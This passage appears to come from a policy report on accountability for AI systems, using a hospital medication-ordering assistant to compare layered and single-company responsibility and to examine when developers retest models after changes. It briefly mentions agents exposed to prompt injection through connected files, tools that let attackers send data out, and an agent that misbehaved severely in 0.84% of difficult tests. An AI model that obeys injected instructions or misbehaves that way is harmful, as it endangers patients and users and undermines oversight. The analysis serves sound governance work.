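Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is a summary of the literature and that nobody has tested whether it reduces harm. They also note that a hospital can influence the model's developer only by choosing another supplier, negotiating a contract or relying on the law. They believe accountability most often fails here, between the hospital and the developer. The framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. If the assistant sent orders by itself, the hospital would need limits that apply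 before an order is sent and a way to cancel it afterwards.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) defend a similar division in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*. They argue that developers revise the underlying models unpredictably, so it no longer makes sense to treat an AI application as a product that one identifiable company controls. They call accountability "composable", meaning that each company answers for its own contribution and passes assurances to the next through documents, certificates and contracts. They also warn against making people responsible without giving them real power to intervene. A doctor with two minutes to approve 30 draft orders, for example, would lack that power.

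### The case for one responsible company

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act and the UK and EU rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and concludes that regulators still need to hold the regulated firm primarily responsible. A bank cannot control everything its AI agent does, but it decides where the agent works, what it may do and which customers it deals with. If regulators accepted "the AI did it" as a defence, a firm could escape its duties by automating them. The Dutch data protection authority rejected a version of that defence from the country's tax authority, whose scoring system had wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters.

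Reed and colleagues acknowledge the strongest objection to holding the firm responsible, which is that it may not know about the risks. A supplier may keep them confidential or be unaware of them, or they may arise only when the parts work together. Heavy responsibility can also discourage a firm from looking for risks, because careful monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against it. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators to reach suppliers as well. British financial rules already require a firm that outsources important work to ensure its supplier discloses serious problems and gives auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special contracts for financial firms, which small customers could hardly have negotiated alone.

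For the medication assistant, their reasoning would point first to the hospital, because it is the regulated organisation that uses the AI. But the integrator has more control over how the parts connect. The table compares the layered proposal with a version in which the integrator is the one responsible company:

| Part or task | Layered proposal | Integrator responsible for the whole |
|---|---|---|
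| Language model | Its developer | Integrator, with evidence from the developer |
| Retriever and orchestrating code | Integrator and hospital | Integrator |
| Rule engine | Integrator and hospital | Integrator, with evidence from the vendor |
| Pharmacy tool | Integrator and hospital | Integrator, with notice of changes from the pharmacy |
| Approval of each order | Doctor and hospital | Integrator must test whether doctors catch errors; hospital must give them time |
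| Incidents and compensation | Hospital | Integrator investigates; hospital reports incidents and helps patients |

The layered proposal defines no separate role for the vendor of the rule engine, which develops neither the model nor the application. It also makes two organisations responsible for most of the parts. After the dose-field fault, the hospital could say that the integrator wrote the code, and the integrator could say that the hospital accepted the configuration. "Composable" accountability would not solve the problem either, because the order would be wrong even though the vendor's assurance about its rules was true.

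Making the integrator responsible for the whole system seems better for preventing harm, provided the law requires suppliers to give the integrator the evidence it needs. The layers are still useful as a list of who must keep which records. The hospital should also keep some duties, since the integrator can't stop a ward from giving doctors too little time or letting blood tests go out of date.

### Changes that leave the model alone

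OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially extend what OpenAI's systems can do, and to updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how it offers an existing model, for instance by adding an important feature, if OpenAI decides that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The framework does not require a new review after every change.

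Adding a tool is the change most likely to trigger a review under this policy. ChatGPT agent and dots both went through one, and the EU Code explicitly mentions additional tools. A minor tool might not trigger a review, even though it can do harm if it gives an attacker a way to send data out.

**A new document store** does not trigger its own review. OpenAI can test a connector to Google Drive before launch, but when a user connects a folder, the agent gains thousands of files that no tester has seen. For these files, OpenAI relies on the agent's general resistance to prompt injection and on monitoring. Likewise, if a hospital replaced its collection of drug labels, the model's developer would not review the change.

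Adding a rule also doesn't automatically trigger retesting. When OpenAI changed the confirmation rules for dots before launch, it retested only selected scenarios. This is sensible if those scenarios include situations where the new rule could interfere with an old one. Rules can also distort comparisons. In one set of difficult tests, dots misbehaved severely in 0.84% of cases, slightly less often than the same model in Codex. But dots had their own confirmation rules and gave them higher priority, so the result can't show whether the rules or the rest of the harness made the difference.

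Safeguards can also change soon after release. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it added a note that the original had described an initial version of one set of safeguards. Public change logs like this are helpful only if customers read them.

A model's name may not reveal that the model has changed. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and published a separate system card for it, while Codex and another product kept the July version under the same name. A hospital whose contract said only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could not tell which version its assistant used. The FAA's acceptance letters for software avoid this problem by applying to one exact version.

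None of these policies covers changes that an integrator makes to its own product. If the start-up let its assistant send orders to a second pharmacy network, the model's developer might never hear about it. The result would also not count as a severe risk under the developer's framework. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a fault that injured 50 patients would fall far below the threshold.

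The integrator would have to decide which changes trigger which tests, unless a medical regulator did so first. A new pharmacy connection could require sending dummy orders through the whole assistant, including some where the connection is lost. New drug labels could require asking the assistant a set of questions with known answers. For a new dose rule, the integrator could run last month's orders through the old and new versions and compare the results. If 40 of 2,000 orders came out differently, a pharmacist could read all 40 in an afternoon. A few of the orders with unchanged results would also need checking, in case the rule had failed to act where it should.
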